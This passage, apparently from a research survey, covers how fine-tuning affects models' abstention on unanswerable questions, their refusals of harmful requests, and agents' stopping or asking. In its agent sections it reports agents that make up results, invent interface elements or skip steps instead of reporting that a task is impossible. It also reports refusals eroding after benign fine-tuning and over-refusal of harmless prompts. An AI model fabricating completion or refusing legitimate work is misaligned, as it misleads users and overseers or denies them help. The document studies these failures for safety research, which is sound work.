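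They also tried six other problems from a pool labeled unanswerable. Training on four of them brought abstention to 80–83%, while the other two left it at 47.3% and 49.3%. Li and Gu attribute the two low results to intricate wording that makes even the teacher hesitate. But both problems seem solvable as written. One says that two angles of a triangle are two and three times the smallest, and asks for the largest. The angles add up to 180 degrees, so the smallest is 30 and the largest is 90. The other asks for the smallest number of coins that meets certain conditions, and 155 meets them if the stated minimum of 200 includes a newly found bag. A teacher that treated these problems as solvable would have been right, and its responses would have given the student no examples of abstaining. The two results support the main finding, but they also show that some of the "unanswerable" labels are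 wrong.

Li and Gu had selected those six problems by how much the teacher and student disagreed before training. The two solvable problems showed the least disagreement, about 0.02 on the scale of the loss. The payphone problem gave the best result, though its disagreement was only 0.04, which ranked 541st of 599. Measuring disagreement can therefore help rule out useless examples, where it is very low, but it doesn't identify the best one.

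### Detection without action, and its unknown cause

The student is unlikely to have learned from one problem how to spot a missing detail in physics or history. To check this, Li and Gu had a judge read only the reasoning for all 404 unanswerable questions. The original Qwen3-4B explicitly recognized that something was missing, ambiguous or inconsistent in 316 of them (78%), but still gave an unsupported answer in 135 of those 316 (42.7%). After training, it recognized the problem in 356 cases and gave an unsupported answer in only 16 of those (4.5%).

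Li and Gu got a similar result with probes, which they fitted to the original model's internal activity and then applied unchanged to the trained model. The probes' average score for telling answerable from unanswerable questions was 0.957 before training and 0.955 after, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training thus changed how the model responded to unanswerable questions but barely changed its internal distinction between the two kinds.

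One answer counted as unsupported was to a question about what six weeks of physical therapy cost at 125 dollars an hour, which didn't say how many hours the patient had. The original model wrote in its working that there wasn't enough information, but reasoned that the user was asking for an answer and the problem was probably meant to be solvable. It gave 750 dollars and added that this assumed one hour a week. The judge counted this as a failure, though many users would be content with a stated assumption. The 42.7% therefore includes some answers that voiced doubt. A model that doesn't state its assumption, as s1.1 didn't with the ladder, is much more likely to mislead someone.

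Of the possible causes set out at the start, the one that best fits these results is that the model still detects the cue but doesn't act on it. Ten updates on a single problem would be very unlikely to produce such broad improvement if training had erased the distinction or the model had never learned it. This conclusion applies to Qwen3-4B and probably to its 8B relative, but it may not apply to the DeepSeek model that Gu and colleagues tested, whose written reasoning didn't mention most of the gaps.

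None of this shows which stage of training made the model answer. Li and Gu blame training that rewards correct final answers on solvable problems. But they began with finished Qwen3 models and tested no earlier version, so the habit could equally have come from imitation or from pretraining on textbooks in which nearly every exercise has a solution. The Tülu comparison separates the stages, and it found that abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply with SFT. But it measured only the final responses, not whether the models had noticed the gaps. Because the Tülu checkpoints are public, researchers could combine the two approaches by fitting probes to the pretrained model and applying them after SFT. This would test whether the ability to detect missing information survives when abstention falls.

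## Refusals after fine-tuning on harmless tasks

Most chat models refuse some requests outright because they are harmful, such as a request for help with a robbery. Developers deliberately train models to do this, so researchers can start with a model that already refuses reliably and measure how often it still refuses after further training. In the experiments below, the further training is on harmless tasks, much as a company might fine-tune a chat model on its own customer emails, which contain no dangerous requests to refuse.

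Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat, both long out of date. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca and one through Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which pairs instructions with images. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5, the most harmful.

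| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

Newer open models lose refusals too. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using only 1,600 examples for each. The five datasets were Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (general instructions for the first two, programming for the third), GSM8K (school math problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They counted how many of 288 harmful requests each version complied with. The ranges below cover the runs that trained only small adapters on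 four of the models.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After math or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

Across the seven models in the main experiment, Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. Compliance also depended on the random seed, which could change it by as much as 26 points.

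### Why missing refusals can't be the whole cause

Fine-tuning on GSM8K's math problems or MedQA's medical exam questions barely weakened refusals, except that GSM8K raised compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Like Alpaca, neither dataset contains refusals of harmful requests, so their absence alone doesn't explain why Alpaca weakened refusals much more.

One likely reason for the difference is resemblance. Harmful requests in these tests are mostly short commands, as are the requests in Alpaca, so an update from Alpaca has more in common with them than an update from a math problem. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K and tested it on 100 harmful requests written to look like math problems. Harmful responses rose from 4% to 22%. On a standard set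 of direct harmful requests, they rose only from 0.19% to 0.26%, though on a set chosen to cover more vulnerable topics they rose from 2.75% to 11%. (All 100 math-like requests asked for much the same thing, a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior.)

A second control keeps the training questions and changes the answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models trained on Dolly's answers with models trained on their own answers to the same questions. Neither set of answers was meant to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but the models trained on their own answers lost far less safety, and after one pass through the data they had become slightly safer. So the loss depends heavily on how the new answers differ from what the model would have written.

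The gradient argument from the opening section leads to the same conclusion. A safety-trained model is very unlikely to refuse a request for a pancake recipe, so training on a demonstration of the recipe can barely lower the probability of refusing that request. Most of the update comes from the parts of the answer to which the model assigned low probability, and it may weaken refusals of other requests as a side effect.

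### A changed prompt format

Fine-tuning often changes the text around a request, such as the markers that open the user's turn or a standing instruction to be safe. A model might refuse less just because harmful requests now arrive in an unfamiliar format. Lyu and colleagues tested this by varying the training format and the test format separately. The table shows harmful responses to direct requests after training on GSM8K.

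| Format in training | Tested in plain chat format | Tested in Alpaca format | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 4.75% | 0.0% |
| Plain chat format | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca format | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety prompt | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

In each test format, the model trained in that same format complied with harmful requests most often. If an unfamiliar format were causing the compliance, that model would have complied least often. Llama's recommended safety prompt didn't protect the model when it was used in training as well as testing, and the compliance rate rose from 0% to 18.1%. Cao and colleagues also used each model's own chat format throughout, and refusals still fell.

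The prompt format used in fine-tuning affects which prompts the update affects later. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. For the model trained in the plain format, adding the safety prompt kept harmful responses at 1.1%. Its math score rose from 20% to 30%, compared with 33% when it was tested in the plain format.

### Forgetting what is harmful

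Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training. To test whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues trained probes to detect this distinction in each original model's internal activity, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They read the activity at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, at the end of the markers that begin the assistant's turn.

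At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including a Ministral version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. They scored at least 0.9987, where 1 is perfect. Just before the answer, versions that had lost refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others. The requests that a model then complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

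These models therefore still detect the cue but act on it less, much as Qwen3-4B detected missing information and answered anyway. The near-perfect scores are partly due to the harmful and harmless requests coming from different collections. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, and the versions that had lost refusals kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request.

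General drift accounts for part of the change. A probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse at the position just before the answer, but its decline was much less closely tied to the loss of refusals. In all eight models, every version that had lost refusals kept less of the harmfulness signal than every version that hadn't. The same was true of the length signal in only two models.

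*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds a causal test by transferring internal activity between versions of a model to see whether its behavior changes. The internal signal for refusing remained after fine-tuning on harmless tasks, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. Intervening in the final layers restored refusals.

### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The pretrained model, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A text that opens as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can achieve most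 of its effect by making such openings more likely.

Fine-tuning on harmless tasks can disturb refusals. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first few tokens, which may also change how the model begins its response to a harmful request. Training Llama on summaries of conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, and to 25.5% after more than 600. Gemma 1.1 7B's rate barely changed on the same data.

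This explanation fits several of the earlier results. Training a model on its own answers, which start the way it would normally start, did little damage. Cao and colleagues also found the main change just before the model produces its first word. However, a model's own answers match its usual style throughout, so that control doesn't isolate the effect of the opening.

The 2024 team tried to isolate it by penalizing the model for moving away from its original probabilities, strongly on the first five tokens and weakly on the rest. After fine-tuning on summaries, this cut harmful responses from 23.4% to 3.2%, and summary quality fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. But a weak penalty on every token cut them to 3.9% with no loss of quality. The stronger penalty on the first tokens therefore made little difference with harmless data, though it mattered a great deal with deliberately harmful data, where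 the weak penalty failed.

A more direct test would give the same summaries the opening that Llama expected and change nothing else. The opening still wouldn't explain everything. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that after training on harmful data, a coding model often went on to give harmful content even when it was over 90% likely to begin with a refusal.

### Adding refusals to the same data

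The most direct way to test whether missing refusals matter is to add refusals to the task data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues did this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, and Lyu and colleagues did it when fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K.

| Task data and test | Refusals added | Before training | Task data alone | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 330 harmful requests | 250 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% |
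| Alpaca, 330 harmful requests | 500 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 19.7% |
| Alpaca, 330 harmful requests | 1,000 | 5.5% | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| GSM8K, direct harmful requests | 2,483 | 2.75% | 11.0% | 0.25% |
| GSM8K, math-like harmful requests | 2,483 | 4% | 22% | 14% |

Adding refusals helped every time, but this doesn't prove that their absence caused the loss, since examples of refusing could counteract damage from any cause. With Alpaca, more than half of the increase remained, and adding four times as many refusals didn't reduce it further.

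The GSM8K results show that the effect of adding refusal examples depends heavily on how a request is phrased. The added examples were mostly refusals of one-sentence commands. They more than reversed the loss of refusals on such commands, but helped much less with harmful requests phrased as math problems. Tool-calling models had the same limitation when the added examples showed missing tools but not unsuitable ones.

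The added refusals in both experiments came from Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model without safety training, so their experiment taught the model to refuse rather than restoring refusals it had lost. They trained it on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 100 and 2,000 safe responses to harmful instructions, most of them refusals. Without the safe responses, 44 of the model's first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make its responses much less harmful, with little change in its results on general tests.

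With 2,000, the model declined more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. (In tool-calling models, stock refusals spread even to requests with a suitable tool.) Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that look harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests adding one such prompt for every harmful prompt. In an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%, but attempts to get around the model's refusals succeeded more often. Their success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one way of choosing the harmful prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with another.

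### Preserving refusals during fine-tuning

*DataRx* (2026) treats the choice of which refusals to mix in as the main problem. It found that adding randomly chosen safety examples gave very inconsistent results on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, and proposes selecting the examples that best correct the damage from fine-tuning.

Developers can also have the original model rewrite each task answer in its own words before fine-tuning on it, as in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). The control with models' own answers suggests why this could help. The method may not stay safe over many rounds, though, because *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found that repeatedly training a model on its own harmless outputs can weaken its safety.

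*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead changes the training method to try to preserve the model's internal geometry while it learns the task. On GSM8K, it preserved refusals much better than ordinary adapter training in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with competitive math scores. Ordinary training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in both models, whereas Cao and colleagues found no loss in Llama 3.1 8B, so the size of the problem depends on the training settings or the safety test. The method may reduce performance on the task. In a separate test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.5% on GSM8K with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with ordinary adapters.

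## Agents trained on completed tasks: stopping, asking and reporting failure

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. A chat model usually refuses in the first words of its reply, but an agent may have no reason to stop until it has worked for an hour. A coding agent might discover on its fortieth step that the bug report leaves out a crucial error message, or that it has no password for the database it has to repair. It should then ask for what is missing, or say that it couldn't finish and why.

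Developers often train agents on trajectories, which are records of every action and observation in a run. A strong model attempts thousands of tasks, an automatic checker keeps the successful runs, and another model, the student, learns to reproduce them. The checker's definition of success therefore determines which acts appear in the student's training data.

### What the checkers keep

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, describe this process for a deep research agent, which searches the web over many steps to answer a hard question. They generated 66,000 questions about obscure subjects, each with a reference answer. Stronger models attempted the questions, and the team dropped a run as soon as it failed one of five checks:

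1. No tool returned an empty result or an error.
2. Every message followed the required format.
3. The run was between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens long.
4. The final answer meant the same as the reference answer.
5. A language model found no invented search results, false claims about tools or faulty logic.

About 33,000 runs passed. The fourth check excludes any run that ends with "I couldn't find this", because that never matches the reference. It also excludes runs that end in a question to the user, and none of the agent's four tools can reach a person anyway. The first check removes a good reason to voice doubt as well as the act itself, because the student never sees a search that returns nothing. The fifth check does favor honesty, since it removes runs that reach the right answer by making up evidence.

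These rules make sense because the team intended every question to have an answer. The filter probably discarded few correct reports of failure. The larger gap is that the pool included no impossible questions.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a research agent whose training favors persistence at several stages. Its developers took some early training data only from successful runs. When they cleaned the expert runs for SFT, the faults they targeted included failing to retry after an error. They then trained on pairs of better and worse runs. Even the worse run had to give a valid final answer, so no pair compared a wrong answer with an admission of failure.

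Retrying is often right, because a page that fails to load may load a second later. But a student also needs examples in which the page is permanently gone. *StateForge* (2026) disturbs the environment in some training runs so that the agent has to recover. However, it checks those runs against the same completed result as the undisturbed ones, so the student learns that obstacles can always be overcome.

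*Motif 3* (2026), a report on a language model with 314 billion parameters, describes a way to use failed runs. The developers trained a preliminary model, found the decisions where its failed runs tended to go wrong, and collected corrected actions for similar situations, each with its preceding history. A corrected action could be a question or an early stop, though the description mentions neither. For software tasks, they kept only runs whose changes passed the tests.

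### A thousand runs through the filter

Suppose a strong model attempts 1,000 tasks, 100 of which are impossible. It stops on 60 of the impossible tasks and makes up a result on the other 40.

| Outcome | Runs | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Possible task, correct result | 630 | 630 |
| Possible task, wrong result | 180 | 0 |
| Possible task, gave up or asked | 90 | 0 |
| Impossible task, stopped and said why | 60 | 0 |
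| Impossible task, made-up result | 40 | 0 |

The strong model stopped on 60% of the impossible tasks, but the student's training data contain no stops. They also contain no impossible tasks, so they don't directly teach the student to continue when a task can't be done. Whether training makes the student stop less often on such tasks depends on how much its internal representations of possible and impossible tasks overlap, as in the worked example with the missing address.

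A checker that misses some made-up results makes things worse. If it passes five of the 40, the student trains on five impossible tasks that the agent appears to complete. The training data then include signs that a task is impossible, but always paired with the wrong response, a made-up result.

If the developer kept the 60 correct stops, they would make up 8.7% of the data, close to the share that Lin and colleagues found best for single tool calls. But the checker would have to distinguish them from the 90 runs in which the agent gave up or asked on a possible task, and some of those would look much the same. The developer therefore needs tasks known to be impossible.

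Some training sets include tasks that call for asking or declining. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains customer-service agents partly on existing collections of ambiguous, changing and infeasible requests. Of 1,482 airline runs, 605 involve an ambiguous request and 787 an infeasible one. Of 2,872 retail runs, the counts are 987 and 534. Filtering runs for success can keep examples of asking and declining if the definition of success includes these acts.

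### Coding agents and vague bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) tested whether coding agents ask questions when a bug report lacks essential details. It used 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose issues people had checked for completeness. GPT-4o rewrote each issue with much less detail, and a second copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full version and could answer questions.

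Agents given no instruction about asking questions almost never asked any. When they were required to ask, all six models fixed significantly more of the vague issues, up to 74% more than when they worked without answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

In another experiment, the agent received either the full or the vague version and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt said it could ask if anything was unclear, and a strong one said questions were critical to success.

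| Model | Failed to ask, neutral | Failed to ask, strong | Asked needlessly, neutral | Asked needlessly, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the stronger prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek-V2, oddly, asked less.

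Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions when asking was optional. When it had to ask, it averaged six questions per issue and obtained more information than any other model, so it was able to write useful questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw it ask which files to change, receive the answer, and then search the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed procedure for this type of benchmark. Training on many similar successful runs could produce that habit. The researchers suggest that some training approaches may be at fault, but they tested only the finished model.

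The test may overstate how often the better models fail to ask. It counts only questions in the first three turns, and the Claude Sonnet models tend to explore the code first and then ask about what they couldn't find. The rewritten issues contain fewer code snippets and error messages than real vague issues, so the cue to ask is unusually strong.

Newer benchmarks often make asking for clarification part of the task. *SWE-Clar* (2026) covers current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but every agent goes through a clarification stage before its code is evaluated. *ClarEval* (2026) instructs the agent to ask whenever a request is ambiguous. Both can measure how good an agent's questions are, but they give little evidence of whether it would ask unprompted.

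*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries into three groups: the agent asks for clarification, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of noticing the vagueness. This is fairer than counting questions alone, because a user can correct a stated assumption such as "I assumed you meant 2025".

### Tasks that no agent can finish

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, generated impossible tasks automatically. They had several models complete ordinary tool-use tasks, noted which tools appeared in every successful run, and removed those tools. If every successful run used the payment tool, for example, an agent without it probably can't place the order. This produced 1,036 tasks, and people who checked 283 of them agreed that over 94% were impossible.

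The team told each model to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The table shows how often some of the nine models continued anyway, averaged over four sets of tasks. The last column covers one of those sets, τ-bench, which involves long conversations with retail and airline customers.

| Model | Success on original tasks | Continued on impossible tasks | Continued on impossible τ-bench tasks |
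|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

Skill at completing tasks doesn't explain these differences. The largest and smallest Qwen models succeeded about equally often on possible tasks, but the smaller one continued far more often on impossible ones. The measure doesn't count mistaken stops on possible tasks, so an agent that always stopped would get a perfect score. Some of GPT-5.5's advantage could therefore come from general caution.

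Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%. Many of these models can apparently spot a missing tool when planning is a separate job, which again suggests that detecting the cue and acting on it are different problems.

Cheng and colleagues also found that several models gave correct answers even though the necessary tools were missing, probably because the models had seen the benchmark in training. A checker that looked only at answers would keep those runs. They are real examples of the leak in the thousand-run case, because the agent completed a task when it should have reported a missing tool.

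Agents that operate ordinary software make similar mistakes. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes office tasks with an impossible step, such as filling in a form field that doesn't exist. The agents could report that a task was infeasible, but some instead invented buttons, skipped the step or submitted the form early. One agent, told to select a nonexistent column called "Company eye", chose "Company". *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a Claude Sonnet 4 agent asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. YouTube dates from 2005, but the agent sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling. These cases don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that giving an agent a way to stop doesn't ensure that it will stop when it should.

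### How often Claude Code pauses

Some agents do stop and ask in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it paused more often than people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts the figures at 16.4% of turns for Claude's questions and 7.1% for human interruptions.

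Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% to get test results or other diagnostic information. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%.

These figures don't measure how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, which has the agent propose a plan before it acts, could affect the rate. Anthropic also reports that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. So an agent can be useful for long coding jobs and still pause regularly, at least when its developer trains it to.

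### Other reasons an agent keeps going

None of these tests compares an agent before and after training on successful runs, so other causes could produce the same behavior.

Instructions also affect whether an agent asks questions. In Ambig-SWE, stronger encouragement to ask was enough on its own to make Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask far more often. Instructions to keep working until the job is done would presumably make a product's agent ask less often. The program that runs the agent can also affect whether it reports failure. If MiroThinker runs out of turns, the program discards its work and restarts it, up to five times. On the last attempt, the agent has to return the best answer it has, so it would answer even if training had left it willing to admit failure.

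Reinforcement learning after SFT is another plausible cause. In Motif 3's training on terminal tasks, where the agent types commands into a computer, a successful run earned a reward of 1 and any other run earned 0, so admitting failure earned no more than a wrong result, as in Tülu's reinforcement learning. To choose prompts for reinforcement learning, the Motif team also ran the model on each candidate four to eight times and removed those it never solved, which would remove most impossible tasks.

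A separate part of Motif 3's training did reward the model for admitting that it didn't know. On difficult questions, a correct answer earned 1, a partial one 0.666, an admission of not knowing 0.333 and a wrong answer 0. Ignoring partial answers, a guess has a higher expected reward than an admission only when its chance of being right is above one third. The developers then combined the model trained this way with the terminal agent and five other specialists. Caution learned on questions might carry over to terminal tasks, but nothing in the terminal reward would encourage it.

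### Varying the failed runs in the data

A developer could isolate the effect of the data by training two students on the same successful runs and adding correct stops on impossible tasks to only one student's data. The developer would then test both on new impossible tasks, and on possible ones to catch needless stopping. None of the agent studies described here does this. The closest is Kovalenko and Redchych's work on single tool calls, where adding examples of declining near misses restored most of the lost behavior.

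*Terminal-World* (2026) trained terminal agents with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 5,700 successful and failed runs, and varied whether the failed runs were included. Removing the failed runs reduced task success more than shrinking the dataset did. Keeping them but training the model to make them less likely reduced success further. The developers suggest that failed runs cover harder tasks and contain more examples of correcting errors.

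This is good evidence that a strict success filter can throw away useful material. It doesn't show that the discarded runs would teach an agent to stop, because the experiment measured completed tasks, and an agent can fail without admitting it. The same limitation applies to methods that train on negative examples, such as *Learning from Failure* (2024), which *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) cites as a way to fine-tune agents. A failed run can teach an agent what to avoid, but it doesn't show when to ask or give up.

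### Training on the recovery but not the mistake

A model that learns by imitating failed runs may copy the errors along with the corrections. *Searching Videos as Trees* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the errors in the record but training only on the good moves.

Their agent answers questions about long videos by searching for the few seconds that contain the evidence. It can zoom in on a segment, zoom back out, move to a neighboring segment or answer. If the question is what is visible through a window on the 22nd floor of a building, the agent might zoom in on the ground-floor ticket booth by mistake. It should then detect the mistake, zoom out and try elsewhere.

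A program that knew where the evidence was generated the training runs, some with deliberate wrong turns. After two consecutive steps in the wrong place, it always turned back. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's reasoning and action at that step, the loss for one run is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a deliberate mistake and 1 for a move worth copying. The student sees the wrong turn in $h_t$ when it learns to zoom out, but training never makes the wrong turn itself more likely. DAgger has a similar aim in driving, except that the learner makes its own mistakes and an expert labels them.

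The team compared this with training on direct paths to the evidence. Both trained versions then went through reinforcement learning. The overlap score measures how closely the agent's chosen segment matched the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Training | Overlap score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 12.8 | 20.9% |
| Direct paths only | 10.4 | 31.3% |
| Detours and recoveries | 16.8 | 36.4% |

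Training on direct paths improved the agent's answers but made it worse at locating the evidence than it was without training. Adding detours reversed that loss. Among the agent experiments here, this is the clearest sign that flawless demonstrations can weaken a model's ability to recover when things go wrong. Recovery is different from stopping, asking or reporting failure, though, and the scores measure how well the agent searched, not how often it turned back.

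These runs all still end in an answer because every training question has one. The same masking could teach an agent to report failure. A developer would keep the unsuccessful attempts as context and train only on a final message that says what the agent tried and why it couldn't finish. In the thousand-run example, the developer could even use the 40 runs with made-up results by cutting each one just before the agent makes up a result and writing an honest ending.

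## Teaching the missing acts with rewards and preferences

Demonstrations show a model what to do, but not how bad each alternative would be. Suppose a customer in a shop full of jackets asks "What size is that jacket?" and the demonstrator asks which jacket the customer means. If the model gives the demonstrated question a probability of 50%, its loss is the same whether the other 50% goes to asking a slightly redundant question or to giving the size of the wrong jacket. A reward can score those two mistakes differently.

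### When a question is worth its cost

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, use a simple reward for this kind of request. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and each question costs 0.1. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing is worth

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

on average. If one question would settle the matter, asking and then answering is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore better whenever $p$ is below 95%. With two equally likely jackets, a guess is worth 0 and a question 0.9. With only one jacket, answering immediately earns 1, and a needless question wastes 0.1. A wrong answer costs 2 points compared with a right one, 20 times as much as a needless question.

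A question can be worth asking even if it leaves more than one possible answer. If it raises the chance of a correct answer from $p$ to $q$, the gain is $2(q - p) - 0.1$. With eight jackets, a question that halves the possibilities raises the chance from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of 0.15, even though the model must then guess among the remaining four. A question about the brand loses 0.1 if all eight jackets are the same brand.

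If the customer is in such a hurry that asking a question carries a penalty of 1.2, guessing between two jackets becomes the better choice. A developer using rewards can make this change by editing one number and retraining, whereas imitation requires new demonstrations. The penalty can't be zero, though. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* that an agent with no penalty for questions could keep asking forever, because each reply makes a correct answer more likely.

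Their own method is a compromise between imitation and reinforcement learning. It trains on recorded conversations but multiplies the log-probability of the model's turns by the reward $r$ for the whole conversation:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t) \right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation before turn $t$ and $a_t$ is what the model wrote next. Keeping only the best conversations for SFT amounts to setting $r$ to 1 above some cutoff and 0 below it, which treats a barely acceptable conversation like an excellent one.

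### Imitating an ideal questioner, then adding rewards

Khebour and Krishnaswamy compared training by imitation with training by rewards on shopping dialogues in which a customer refers to an object in a scene. The model receives a list of candidate objects with details such as brand, price and position. It can ask up to three questions, which a program answers truthfully, before it names an object.

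For the demonstrations, they wrote a program that knows the right object and always asks about the detail that best divides the remaining candidates. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on this program's choices in 29,635 dialogues, most of them synthetic variations on real ones. From that starting point, they tried three kinds of reinforcement learning:

- GRPO samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.
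- ArCHer also trains a second network to estimate the value of each action.
- BACE, their own method, freezes the imitation-trained model and has it write both a question and an answer at each turn. A separately trained chooser picks one.

The last two columns of the table show how often the model asked exactly as many questions as the ideal questioner and then named the right object.

| Training | Average reward | Right object | On time and right, two questions needed | On time and right, three or more needed |
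|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 78.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT | 0.938 | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| SFT, then ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| SFT, then BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Before training, the model asked something in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed no question and answered 73.9% of the ambiguous ones without asking. It would have earned more, 0.584, by never asking. Imitation fixed nearly all of this, and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. GRPO and ArCHer even made the model more likely to stop one question too early. (On a separate development set, the averages imply that one of the five GRPO runs never asked at all, which is hard to reconcile with the test results.)

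BACE's lead in the last column comes from only 48 dialogues. Unlike the other methods, BACE also had a program that kept track of which objects the replies had ruled out. On over 99% of turns, BACE's chooser followed the rule of asking while more than one object remained. Training could also be fragile, as four shorter runs with the same random seed ended with rewards on the development set between 0.712 and 0.932.

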